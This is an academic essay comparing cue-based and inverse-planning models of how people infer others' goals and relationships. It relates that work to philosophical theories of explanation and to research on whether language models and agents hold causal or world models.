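Simple cues had already done well at identifying simple goals. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) showed 20 adults animations of a large figure and a small one in a maze. The small figure wanted to reach a flower or a tree. The large one might have the same kind of goal, or might want to help or hinder the small one. In the paper's planning model, a helper is better off when the other figure gets what it wants, and a hinderer is worse off. This definition of helping covers pushing the small figure along, moving a boulder out of its way and stepping aside, even though these actions look quite different.

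The rival model combined ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures and whether the large one was getting closer to the tree, using weights that Ullman and colleagues fitted to people's judgments. Overall, its predictions correlated at .77 with those judgments, against .83 for inverse planning. The cue model did better on judgments about the flower and tree goals (.85 and .90, against .79 and .77), but worse on helping and hindering (.67 and .66, against .86 and .81). In many scenes where people were sure the large figure was helping, or sure it was hindering, the cue model gave the two about equal probability.

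The cue model also transferred badly. When Ullman and colleagues fitted it to scenes without a movable boulder and tested it on scenes with one, the correlation fell to .42, and it was .36 when they swapped the two sets of scenes. A boulder creates new ways to help and hinder, and weights learned from scenes without one don't account for them. The planning model needed no new definition of helping, although the researchers had chosen the ranges of some of its settings to fit the scenes well.

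The planning model's judgments sometimes differed from people's. In one scene, the large figure pushes the small one a step towards the flower and then goes to the tree. People saw this as help, but the model didn't classify it that way, because the small figure was so close to the flower that the push hardly benefited it.

In *Adventures in Flatland*, Shu, Kryven and colleagues added physical forces to such scenes, so that figures could push and carry things. Inverse planning combined with a physics simulator again performed best, even compared with a neural network that learned its own cues. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) extends the approach to actions two people take together and uses the same model to infer their relationship.

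### A network that uses visual relations

In the experiments of Baker and Ullman, the researchers who built the planning models also chose the cues for the competing cue-based models. A model that uses a short list of cues can fail because people don't rely on cues, or because the list leaves out the ones they rely on.

In 2023, two researchers at Johns Hopkins University published SocialGNN, a stronger cue-based model. This neural network classifies the relationship between two animated figures as friendly, neutral or adversarial. It receives each frame as a graph, with a node for every figure and object and a link between any two that touch. The nodes carry information such as position, speed and size. The network combines the frames over time to produce a label, without simulating physics or listing possible goals.

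The animations came from *PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 500 scenes in which two figures move around a walled space with objects they can carry. The paper also introduced SIMPLE, an inverse planning model for these scenes. SIMPLE proposes goals, strengths and a relationship for the two figures, simulates how such figures would move, and favours the proposals whose simulated paths best match the animation.

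Each model had an advantage in the comparison. SIMPLE contains the same planner and physics engine that produced the animations, so its assumptions about how the figures behave are more accurate than any model's assumptions about real people would be. SocialGNN learned from people's judgments of the scenes, which SIMPLE never trained on.

On familiar kinds of scene, SocialGNN agreed with people's most common answer more often than SIMPLE did. The researchers then trained SocialGNN on 400 scenes and tested it on the other 100, of which 80 had new layouts and nine showed new kinds of interaction. SIMPLE was more accurate on this test, though it used thousands of times as much computing power. A similar network that received the same visual information as a plain list, including which figures and objects were touching, did worse than SocialGNN, so how a network organises the cues evidently matters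 as well as which cues it gets.

Each model also predicted some of the variation in people's answers that the other missed. On the familiar scenes, SocialGNN's predictions correlated with people's answers at .43 after controlling for SIMPLE's, and SIMPLE's correlated at .14 after controlling for SocialGNN's. On the 100 test scenes, the correlations were .34 and .33. The researchers took this as a sign that people use both visual and mental-state strategies.

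### When a tug of war looks like teamwork

SocialGNN did much worse in a later test on the same collection. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorted the 100 test scenes into four types. In the competing scenes, both figures want the same object but want to take it to different places. SocialGNN did not identify the relationship correctly in any of these scenes, while SIMPLE was right 91 percent of the time.

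Random guessing among three labels would have been right about a third of the time, so the network was systematically wrong. Ying and colleagues attribute this to scenes that resemble a tug of war, in which both figures hold the object and move with it, much as they would if they were carrying it together. The network labelled these figures friendly. SIMPLE can simulate two figures who share a destination, and they would move less jerkily than the figures in these scenes.

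The competing category is small. SIMPLE's accuracy in it was .91 on relationships and .59 on goals, with wide margins of error. Those figures would match 10 correct answers out of 11 scenes and 13 out of 22 goals. People identified 76 percent of the goals in these scenes. SIMPLE often mistook a figure that wanted the object for one that wanted to thwart its rival, an error that gets the goal wrong but still implies an adversarial relationship.

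The two studies also gave SocialGNN different tasks. The original network only had to choose one of three relationships. Ying and colleagues also had their version pick each figure's goal from 36 possibilities, so they added the landmarks to its graph and trained it on both tasks at once. These changes may have affected its judgments of relationships, so its score of zero is not a direct test of the original.

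The two studies also defined correct answers differently. The 2023 researchers trained and scored the network using people's most common judgment, while Ying and colleagues used the goals and relationships that the simulator had assigned to the figures. People often see friendship or hostility between figures that the simulator gave unrelated goals, so a network can match people's judgments and still score poorly against the simulator. But Ying and colleagues also compared the models with the answers of 200 people. SIMPLE's predictions correlated with those answers at .82 for goals and .78 for relationships, while all the alternatives stayed below .6.

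The amount of training is less certain, because the paper describes it in two ways. It first divides the collection into 320 scenes for training, 80 for checking progress and 100 for testing, as Netanyahu and colleagues did, but later describes training SocialGNN on all 500. Training on all 500 would mean the network had already seen the test scenes and their answers, and it would be odd for it to then get every competing scene wrong, so 320 is more plausible. If that figure is right, this version had a harder task than the original and a fifth fewer scenes to learn from.

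A model can get 11 scenes out of 100 wrong and still score well overall, so the original SocialGNN might have made the same mistake. Touching and moving together are good cues to friendship in most scenes, but they are misleading in a tug of war. A reader of messages could make the same kind of mistake by taking warm wording as willingness to accept an offer, since people also write warmly to soften a refusal.

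Ying and colleagues also tested an inverse planning model without physics, which identified only 35 percent of the goals in scenes where the figures acted independently. It could not work out, for example, whether a figure was strong enough to push an object to a landmark.

*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning model in which the agent has a body. In one experiment, 60 people either watched the start of a block-building task and chose which of two structures the builder was aiming for, or saw the finished structure and chose the builder's first move. The model, which simulated hands, effort and falling blocks, made predictions that correlated at .88 with people's answers. It did better than rules based on how far the blocks had to move and than OpenAI's GPT-5.

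Shah and colleagues also recorded how long people took. They answered faster when the model strongly favoured one option, with a correlation of −.54, and the model explained more of the variation in response times than people's own ratings did. This is some evidence about how people reach their judgments, which agreement on the answers alone can't provide. But Shah and colleagues claim only to have described the problem people solve, and they allow that the mind may approximate the solution using a collection of smaller models.

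### Both models in the same brain regions

In *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain* (2026), Malik, Kim and colleagues then looked for the two kinds of computation in the brain. The team included SocialGNN's creators and one of the creators of SIMPLE. They scanned people watching 50 ten-second clips from PHASE and analysed data from 25 of the participants. For every pair of clips, they measured how much the activity pattern in a brain region differed and how much each model's output differed. A model matches a region if clips with similar model outputs also produce similar activity there.

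SocialGNN and SIMPLE both matched activity in the right posterior superior temporal sulcus, which responds when people see others interact, and in the right temporoparietal junction, which is active when people think about others' beliefs. The researchers had predicted that SocialGNN would match the first region and SIMPLE the second, but they found no significant difference between the models. Each model explained some activity that the other did not. These results held when the researchers removed the small area where the two regions overlapped.

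Malik and colleagues divided each clip into two-second windows and found that SocialGNN's match with brain activity rose early and then declined, while SIMPLE's grew gradually. The difference was statistically significant in the first region and just short of significance in the second (p = .062). They had not planned this analysis in advance. The pattern could mean that people see a relationship quickly and work out goals afterwards. It could also arise because the figures' goals become clear only towards the end of the clips. These brain scans are too slow to show whether each region does both jobs or the two regions rapidly exchange results.

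Malik and colleagues chose clips on which the two models' outputs were only weakly correlated (.27). This made it easier to detect what each model contributes separately, but the results don't show how often the models would disagree in ordinary scenes.

### One process or two

Two models can each explain something unique about people's judgments even if people use only one process. Suppose each model approximates that process with some error. If the errors vary as much as the judgments do and are unrelated to each other, each model will correlate at .71 with people's judgments and at .50 with the other model. After allowing for the other model, each will still correlate at .41 with people's judgments. SocialGNN's correlation on the familiar scenes was close to this, so it could also have come from a single process.

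SIMPLE is a goal-based model, but it also uses cues. Simulating every possible combination of goals and strengths would take too long, so it first uses cues to make a shortlist. A figure that ends up near a landmark, or has been getting closer to it, probably wanted to go there. A small neural network estimates each figure's strength from its speed and acceleration. SIMPLE then simulates the shortlisted combinations and compares the results with the animation.

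A fast network could also have learned its answers from slower planning, as in the amortised inference described earlier. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may do something like this, as do Ying and colleagues.

The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people judge others using a short, fixed list of motion cues. People can tell helping from hindering when the actions look new, and can infer a wish for something that isn't in the scene. They could do this with a single process that starts from cues and checks the results against possible goals, or with a separate visual process that sometimes reaches a judgment without considering goals. Testing people under time pressure might help decide between these explanations. If people have a separate visual process like SocialGNN, they should start to mistake tugs of war for teamwork when they have too little time to think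 about what each figure wants.

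## What explaining a person requires beyond predicting them

A model could match people's judgments of every animated scene and forecast every candidate's next message without showing anyone why the candidates act as they do. Allport thought that understanding a person was more than forecasting correctly, but he defined it only loosely. Philosophers of science have proposed more exact accounts of what an explanation must contain. A large learned combination of cues meets some of these standards and fails others, and whether it meets a standard can depend on whether the standard is applied to the system that makes the predictions or to the person who reads them. If the manager learns from a program only that the candidate has a 20 percent chance of reconsidering, the manager understands her no better, whatever the program represents internally.

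### Collections of relevant facts

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that an explanation is an argument showing that an event was to be expected. In *Statistical Explanation* (1971), Wesley Salmon objected that such an argument can be sound and explain nothing. For example, a man takes his wife's birth control pills, and no man who takes them becomes pregnant, so he doesn't become pregnant. The pills are irrelevant, because he would not have become pregnant anyway. Salmon concluded that the facts in an explanation must change the event's probability but need not make it high. Fewer than one in a hundred of the soldiers who watched an American atomic test in 1957 developed leukaemia, but the radiation could still explain why a particular soldier did.

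This became the statistical-relevance model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out in three parts. If 380 of every 1,000 candidates refuse the firm's offer, someone explaining one refusal first states that overall rate. They then divide the candidates into groups until no further fact would change the rate within any group, and give the rate for each. Finally, they say which group the candidate belongs to. A complete enough version of the scorer's list would contain all of this, so on Salmon's early view the scorer could both predict and explain the refusal.

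The philosopher Michael Scriven objected to views of this sort with a counterexample: a falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it. Salmon answered in 1971 that a widespread drop in air pressure "screens off" the barometer. Once we know that the pressure has dropped over the whole area, the barometer reading makes no further difference to the chance of a storm, so it has no place in the explanation.

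The candidate's question about the hours may be like the barometer. Suppose that 420 of the 1,000 candidates asked about the hours, and that 60 percent of them refused, compared with 22 percent of the others. Suppose also that 400 candidates, including 300 of those who asked, expected the job to take up their evenings. Of these 400, 80 percent refused, compared with 10 percent of the other 600, and in both groups the rate was the same whether or not they had asked. The expectation screens off the question, meaning that once the scorer knows what a candidate expected, knowing whether they asked doesn't improve the prediction. So even by a purely statistical standard, a hidden variable is preferable to the visible cue, if the scorer can find one.

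Screening off still doesn't show what causes what. Perhaps some candidates already expected late work, and this led them both to ask and to refuse. Or perhaps asking led the firm to mention the late work, and candidates refused because they then expected it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a common cause and a chain of causes can produce the same statistical relations, and every percentage in the example fits both explanations. But if the manager stopped taking questions, refusals would stay at 38 percent under the first explanation and fall to 22 percent under the second.

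By his 1978 presidential address, *Why Ask, "Why?"*, Salmon no longer thought a collection of relevant factors was a complete explanation, "or much of anything in the way of an explanation". The statistical regularities themselves need a causal explanation. Long before Newton, sailors knew that the tides followed the moon, and rightly believed they didn't understand why. Salmon also considered Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence that can work out everything that ever happens from the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe at one moment. It could predict perfectly and still not distinguish causes from mere regularities.

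Salmon also noted that inference and explanation tend to run in opposite directions in time. A newspaper report lets us work out many details of an accident, but the report did not cause the accident. Most of the scorer's cues are like that report. The candidate wrote "lovely" and "say no" after she had made up her mind, so these words can be excellent evidence of her decision without being any part of the reason for it.

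In Salmon's later account, explaining an event means tracing the physical processes and interactions that led to it. Woodward, in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, reports that Salmon kept statistical relations only as evidence for causal claims, and doubts that the new account suits complicated systems. Nobody explains the pressure of a gas by following each molecule. A good explanation may instead show that many different starting points would have led to the same result, which makes the result seem less accidental. The candidate's wish for free evenings explains her refusal in this way. She would have refused by phone as well as in writing, and on Sunday as well as on Monday, though her physical movements would have been quite different.

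### Answers to what-if questions

James Woodward's *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) makes this concern with alternatives central to a theory of explanation. On this account, an explanation shows how the outcome would have changed if conditions had been different, and so answers a range of what-if questions. Hitchcock and Woodward specify that these questions are about ideal interventions, which change the proposed cause and affect the outcome only through that change. Controlled experiments are designed to approximate such interventions.

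Deleting "lovely" from the message would change the scorer's estimate but leave the candidate as unwilling as before, whereas offering her fixed hours might change her answer. To find out whether fixed hours make a difference in general, the firm would have to choose at random who gets them. If only candidates who bargain get them, those candidates may differ from the rest in other ways.

A learned combination of cues can pass this test when the offer's terms are among its inputs and the firm has experimented with them. But it may not answer the manager's question about one person. Suppose that 40 percent of candidates accept the ordinary offer, 70 percent accept one with fixed hours, and this candidate refused the ordinary offer. If fixed hours never put anybody off, the extra 30 percent must come from the 60 percent who refuse the ordinary offer, so half of those who refused would have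 accepted fixed hours. But it is also possible that all 60 percent would have accepted fixed hours, while 30 of the 40 percent who accept the ordinary offer would have refused them. The two acceptance rates therefore show only that her chance of accepting fixed hours was between 50 and 100 percent, and a larger experiment would not narrow that range.

Further cues can narrow the range of possible answers, and so can assumptions about what people want. A manager who thinks no one would turn down a job because its hours are fixed will settle on 50 percent for candidates in general, and on a higher figure for one who asked about the hours. The interpreter makes assumptions like these all the time. They may be wrong, but without one the records don't determine an answer.

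*Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"* stresses that, for Woodward, a relationship explains more the better it holds up when circumstances change. If chatbots started writing people's refusals, the link between the word "lovely" and willingness would not survive, but the link between wanting free evenings and refusing late work probably would. Some theorems connect this robustness to having a causal model, though a system can be robust to some changes and fragile under others.

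The manager could also put what-if questions to a program. Editing the message and seeing how the forecast changes tells the manager about the program, because it shows what the forecast depends on. The manager learns about the candidate only if the program's answer to "What if we had offered fixed hours?" matches what she would really have done. By asking many such questions of an accurate program, the manager could come to understand her quite well without ever learning how the program works.

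Under Woodward's theory, beliefs and wishes are causes that explain what people do, because changing them changes what people do. But Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that early versions of the theory can't show that psychological explanations are ever better than fine-grained physical ones. A complete physical account of the candidate's brain, for example, would support answers to every question about her evenings and to countless others, such as what she would have typed after another cup of coffee.

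### Unification and compression

One reason to prefer the wish as an explanation is that it accounts for many facts with few assumptions. *Explanatory Unification* (Kitcher, 1981) develops the view that science explains by unifying, which means deriving many different facts from a few patterns of argument used repeatedly. One pattern for people might be that if someone wants something, believes a certain action is the best way to get it, and is not prevented from acting, she will do it. If she wants free evenings, this pattern yields the question about the hours, the refusal, and a guess about a dinner invitation. The same pattern applies to other people with different wishes and beliefs.

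The scorer also seems to use only one pattern, adding up the weights and reading off the answer, which can produce any conclusion if the weights can be anything for each question. Kitcher dealt with an extreme case of this, in which a single pattern covers everything by deriving each fact from itself. He required that a pattern restrict what people can put into it. The belief-and-wish pattern does so, at least for someone who can't invent a new wish for every action. A sum with separate weights for each question hardly restricts anything until the data have fixed the weights, and then it amounts to a separate rule for each question.

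The unification account also has trouble saying why explanation runs in only one direction. A flagpole's height and the sun's angle explain the length of the pole's shadow. The same laws let us derive the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Kitcher answered that we can explain an object's size by how it came about even if it casts no shadow, so explanations of that kind unify more. Similarly, the belief-and-wish pattern applies to people who never write to the firm. Barnes's *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* (1992) argues that the theory still can't account for the direction of explanation. Laplace's demon illustrates the difficulty, because it can derive the past from the future as widely as the future from the past, but only its derivations of the future are explanations.

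In *Understanding as Compression*, Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes that understanding something means having a compact representation of it from which one can generate whatever information is needed. On this account, someone who remembers fifty separate facts about the candidate understands her less than someone who can produce the same fifty from one accurate idea of what she wants.

A text predictor can be used to compress text by storing each word in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave to that word. A word with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits, and one with a probability of 1/2 takes one. Training the predictor to predict better therefore also trains it to compress better. But what it has learned may not be compact, and the predictor's own length counts toward the total. Ned Block's machine, which contains a list of every sensible conversation, would be useless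 as a compressor because the list would take up more space than it could save.

Wilkenfeld's standard can distinguish between two systems that give identical answers. A learned combination of cues can meet it if it has few parts and each helps answer many questions, as a shared hidden variable does. But a manager who receives fifty correct forecasts from a compact program still has fifty facts to remember.

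A compact representation may not describe causes. A rule that predicts the weather from barometer readings is very compact, but the barometer doesn't cause the weather. A compact representation may also leave out detail about the individual. For example, the Big Five traits predicted people's lives less well than the questionnaire items they summarised.

### Grasping reasons as reasons

These theories treat people much like storms and gases. Another tradition, which the historian and philosopher R. G. Collingwood did much to shape, holds that explaining people requires something more. The candidate's wish for free evenings helped cause her refusal and also counted in favour of it, whereas low air pressure causes a storm without counting in favour of one. On this view, understanding her means seeing the force her reasons had for her, which we do by re-enacting her thinking.

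Jane Heal argued in *Replication and Functionalism* (1986) that people predict one another's thoughts mainly by thinking about the same subject. To work out what a candidate will conclude about a job, the interpreter thinks about the job, starting from the candidate's beliefs. Almost anything could matter, including bus timetables, a sister's wedding or the price of childcare, and nobody has a psychological theory that lists which facts bear on which questions. But an ordinary person can tell that a bus timetable matters to somebody who finishes work at ten.

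Heal's point is partly about method, so a critic could accept it and still say that another method might work as well. Karsten Stueber makes a stronger claim in *Rediscovering Empathy* (2006). He argues that a belief and a wish favour an action only from the person's own point of view, given everything else she thinks. An observer who merely records that she has them doesn't yet see them as reasons. To see them that way, observers have to imagine them as thoughts they could have themselves. Stephen Grimm, in *How Understanding People Differs from Understanding the Natural World* (2016), adds that we have to see what made her goal seem worth pursuing. Suppose she wants her evenings free to count the bricks in her garden wall. Someone who knows this can predict that she will turn down evening invitations, but will still be baffled by her until they learn what she gets out of the counting.

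Hempel answered the older form of this view in 1942. He argued that imagining oneself in another person's place may suggest an explanation but isn't evidence for one, and that a historian who can't imagine being paranoid can still use psychology to explain a paranoid ruler's actions. This is a good answer to anyone who takes a feeling of insight as proof. It doesn't fully answer Stueber, who claims that a historian relying only on psychology has explained the ruler's behaviour without grasping any reasons the ruler may have had.

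Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) raises a harder problem for re-enactment. A person can have a good reason for doing something, and do it, but for a different reason. The candidate may have wanted her evenings free but refused because she disliked the manager. Someone who re-enacts her thought about evenings will find the refusal intelligible but be wrong about why she refused. Davidson concluded that the "because" in such an explanation is causal. If so, re-enactment also needs the what-if test. If the candidate would have refused even an offer with fixed hours, she probably didn't refuse because of her evenings.

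Reasons therefore add to causal explanation without replacing it. The interpreter can ask whether the candidate was right to refuse, given what she believed, and notice that she wasn't, because the late work was only for the first month. Adding up cues can't address whether she was right, though it may correctly predict that people who misunderstand the offer tend to turn it down.

It is less clear whether a text predictor could re-enact somebody's thinking. A language model uses the same network to answer questions about jobs and to continue a message from someone who is thinking about a job, which somewhat resembles the method Heal describes. Grimm's requirement is harder to apply, since it depends on whether anything can seem worth pursuing to such a system. The manager doesn't have to settle this, because if the program writes that the candidate wants to be home when her children are,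 the manager can understand that reason even if the program reached the sentence from the wording alone. The sentence still has to be true, though, and it is easy to believe an intelligible reason without checking it.

### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett argued that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that others can predict by treating you as a rational agent. He rejected the idea that beliefs are hidden items that a successful predictor might miss. He counted a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete listing.

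Dennett's illustration is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, in alternating black and white blocks, with some of the dots changed at random. Listing all 900 dots takes 900 bits. If one percent are wrong, describing the pattern in a few words and then giving the positions of the nine exceptions, at about ten bits each, takes little more than 90 bits. The saving shrinks as the noise increases, and when half the dots are random changes, no pattern is left. Beliefs are like the blocks. People don't behave exactly as their beliefs and wishes would suggest, but describing them in those terms saves so much that it would be perverse to call the description a fiction.

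Dennett still thought understanding adds something to prediction. In his earlier essay *True Believers*, he imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone, without thinking of anyone as believing anything. They could foresee every movement of a stockbroker placing an order, down to the vibrations of the voice. But they would not see that countless other movements, such as writing the order down instead of phoning, would also have placed it. Dennett thought they would be missing something perfectly objective. So even on his view, to understand people a predictor must also pick up the pattern that makes correct answers easy to get.

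Salmon's work suggests an objection. A car's shadow moving along a road is a pattern of Dennett's kind, easy to predict and simple to describe, but the shadow's position at one moment doesn't produce its position at the next. Salmon's test for this, adopted from Hans Reichenbach, is whether a change made at one point persists. A dent in the car's fender does, but a shadow bent by a wall regains its shape once it has passed. If beliefs were like shadows, they could help us predict behaviour without explaining any of it.

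Beliefs seem to pass the test that the shadow fails. If the manager tells the candidate on Friday that the late work is only for the first month, this can change what she writes on Monday and what she tells her sister in the spring, with no further reminder. On this evidence, anyone who accepts Woodward's theory can treat the belief as a cause without deciding whether it is also a single item in her brain. The same kind of evidence would support treating a belief-like state in a computer program as a cause. Accurate prediction alone would not, because a shadow's movements are predictable too.

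### Language models and the people who use them

Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* asks what people can understand using a model whose workings they can't follow. Sullivan argues that this depends mainly on how much evidence connects the model to the thing in the world they want to understand, and that opacity is mostly not the obstacle. Sullivan calls a lack of this evidence "link uncertainty".

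Two of Sullivan's cases show the difference. A neural network that recognises skin cancer from photographs can contribute to understanding because doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with the disease. Another network guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site, and the researchers who trained it took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network could have been using make-up, grooming or camera angle. Its accuracy did not connect its guesses to hormones, so it could not show why people have the orientation they do, even if someone had been able to interpret its weights.

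Similarly, a manager whose program predicts from wording which candidates will refuse an offer still does not know why they refuse. Surveys of former candidates, or experiments with the terms of the offer, could help explain this. A full account of the program's arithmetic would explain it only if it showed that the program was using something that also influenced the candidates' decisions.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn to the model's own understanding. They start from a remark of Wittgenstein's about the kind of understanding that consists in seeing connections, and look for internal structures that do comparable work. They distinguish three levels:

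- Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had an internal feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers amplified it, the model brought the bridge into answers about other subjects.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts, and can keep track of changes. A network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello kept a record of the board, and when researchers altered that record, it chose moves to suit the altered position.
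- Principled understanding replaces a store of facts with a rule that generates them.

Their main example of principled understanding is a small network that learned addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 makes 13. There are 12,769 such sums. The network first memorised the ones it had trained on and failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100 percent. Neel Nanda and colleagues took the network apart and found that it treated each number as a turn around a circle. To add a and b, it gave every possible answer c a score of roughly this form:

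score of c = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113) over five values of k

Each of the five terms reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, and a wrong answer that does well on one term does badly on others. The researchers had penalised the network for large weights, and the change happened only under this kind of pressure towards simplicity. The result, one short procedure in place of a long table, is very close to Wilkenfeld's idea of understanding. Someone who only used the network to add would not have known this. Nanda and colleagues worked it out by examining the weights and disabling parts of the network.

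Large language models usually combine several mechanisms to do one task. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined an estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms for the final digits. Beckmann and Queloz call these parallel mechanisms. Because philosophers have long associated understanding with economy, they consider whether having so many mechanisms rules out understanding. They suggest that people need simple principles because people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A language model doesn't have this limit, so economy may not be necessary for every form of understanding.

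A model's grasp of the candidate might consist of a thousand small rules, each slightly useful. Kitcher and Wilkenfeld would have to count such a model as understanding less. On Woodward's theory, the number of mechanisms doesn't matter if together they give the right answers when conditions change. But the number does matter to the manager, whose memory is limited. The model might answer every question about the candidate correctly and still have no explanation it could give the manager. It would have to produce a simpler account, which might not match how it reached its own answers.

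The examples in Beckmann and Queloz's paper are mostly bridges, games and sums, which don't involve anyone's reasons for acting. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that even a complete world model of a situation isn't always enough to understand it, though they don't claim that AI systems can't understand. They use "world model" to mean an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change.

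Douglas Hofstadter imagines a computer, built from dominoes that spring back up after falling, that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one particular domino never falls. An observer who tracks every domino can say that it didn't fall because its neighbours didn't, and so on back to the start. A much better explanation is that 641 is prime. Similarly, a reader can check that each step of a mathematical proof is valid without seeing why the steps come in that order.

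Gupta and Pruthi consider the reply that a world model could include "641 is prime" among its states. They answer that if the states can contain anything, no failure of understanding could count against world models, and the states would supply the whole explanation. This is a fair warning about using the term loosely, but it proves less than they suggest. Researchers can test whether a particular system represents primality by looking for a state that distinguishes primes from other numbers and checking whether altering it changes the system's answers. A model of a mind is also more specific, since it has to contain beliefs and wishes that combine to produce action.

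Their remaining case, which they take from Karl Popper, is the closest to the candidate's. In 1913, Niels Bohr proposed that electrons jump between fixed orbits. A student who can picture the jumps accurately still needs to know what problem Bohr was trying to solve to understand the theory. He wanted to explain why atoms give off light only at certain sharp frequencies. The candidate had a problem too, and wrote that she had thought about it all weekend. A model that contained her belief about the late work and her wish for free evenings could predict the refusal. It might still leave out that she had been looking for a year for a job that would let her look after her father, and that this was the nearest she had come. These are further beliefs and wishes, so a fuller model of her mind could include them, but they couldn't be learned from her four sentences.

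## Whether language models hold causal models of people, rules of thumb, or both

In the earlier example, the firm had no records of what happens when it stops taking candidates' questions. It therefore couldn't tell whether refusals would stay at 38 percent, because candidates already expected late work, or fall to 22 percent, because the firm's answer had been putting them off. A program that still makes good decisions after such a change must have got something right about causes as well as past frequencies. Two researchers at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a theorem, which bears on whether a language model could respond well to people in all circumstances without a causal model of them.

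### How choices reveal a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that chooses well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An agent here is anything that picks options to score well on some measure, including a program that labels pictures. The theorem applies to agents whose regret, the amount by which their expected score falls short of the best possible, stays below some limit after every shift in the set.

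The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose a program decides whether the firm should keep a reserve candidate waiting. It scores 1 if it keeps the reserve and the first candidate refuses, or if it releases the reserve and the first candidate accepts, and 0 otherwise. An investigator can't look inside the program but can tell it about changes and see what it decides.

The investigator describes a lottery. With probability q the manager stops taking questions, and otherwise something makes every candidate refuse. If p is the refusal rate without questions, keeping the reserve scores 1 − q + qp on average, and releasing the reserve scores q(1 − p). The two are equal when:

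q = 1 ÷ (2 × (1 − p))

A program with no regret keeps the reserve when q is below this value and releases it when q is above. The investigator can therefore tell which explanation is true from the value of q at which the program switches. If it switches at about 0.81, the refusal rate without questions must be 38 percent, so candidates expected late work before they asked. If it switches at about 0.64, the rate must be 22 percent, so the answer put them off.

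Richens and Everitt repeat this with other shifts. They hold all the variables but one fixed, work out how the remaining one responds, and work backwards from the variables that directly affect the score to the causes of those variables. This recovers the whole network of causes behind the score, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent has some regret, its switching points are slightly off. The errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret while it is small, and weak causal links may disappear from the recovered network.

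The assumptions are demanding:

- The shifts must include changes to every variable in the environment, hidden ones too, and random mixtures of these changes.
- The best choice must depend on what the environment is like. A program that should always keep a reserve needs to know nothing about candidates.
- The agent's decision must not alter the events that determine its score. Keeping a reserve, for example, doesn't make the first candidate refuse. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to some tasks where decisions do have such effects.
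- The investigator must know how the agent's choices are scored.

A few finely balanced environments are exceptions. If a variable affects only how widely scores spread around their average, the best choice never depends on it, so the agent's choices can't reveal it. The agent also knows which shift has occurred, but this doesn't weaken the result, because an agent that has to find out for itself needs at least as much knowledge.

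Richens and Everitt show that the agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that its choices contain the same information as one. Ned Block's machine, which takes its replies from a prepared list, would meet this standard if somebody had listed the right decision for every shift. The theorem therefore concerns the range of what-if questions an agent can handle, which was Woodward's criterion for explanation, and doesn't establish how the agent is organised inside.

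### Many goals and hidden circumstances

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The investigator offers the agent a choice between two goals that it can't both achieve. For example, it could aim for at most ten successes in the next fifty attempts at something, or for more than ten. Its choice shows which outcome is likelier, and a series of such choices narrows down the chance of success on each attempt. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the recovered estimate is off by at most:

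√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If the true probability is 50 percent and the agent succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best, the estimate is within about 11 percentage points for goals of 50 steps and about one point for goals of 5,000 steps. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on simulated agents that failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, and the recovered models were still accurate on average.

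An agent that only has to get the next step right needs no such model, even if it always chooses perfectly, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely that is. Text predictors may still have models, even though they predict one word at a time. They output probabilities, so we can read their expectations about the next word directly. It is less clear what they have learned about the people who produce the words.

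Richens and colleagues also found that coping with changed environments takes more causal knowledge than achieving many goals in a stable one. An agent can plan perfectly without knowing which of two simultaneous variables influences the other, as long as nothing from outside changes one of them. They stress that they proved only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Their proof assumed that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions, though random choices make the recovered model less accurate. If every state looks the same to the agent, it may be impossible to infer anything about the environment from its choices.

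Other people's minds are never fully visible, so reading a stranger is most like the case where an agent has to work out its circumstances. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers two situations that look identical at some moment but call for different actions. It proves that if an agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory at that moment must differ between the two.

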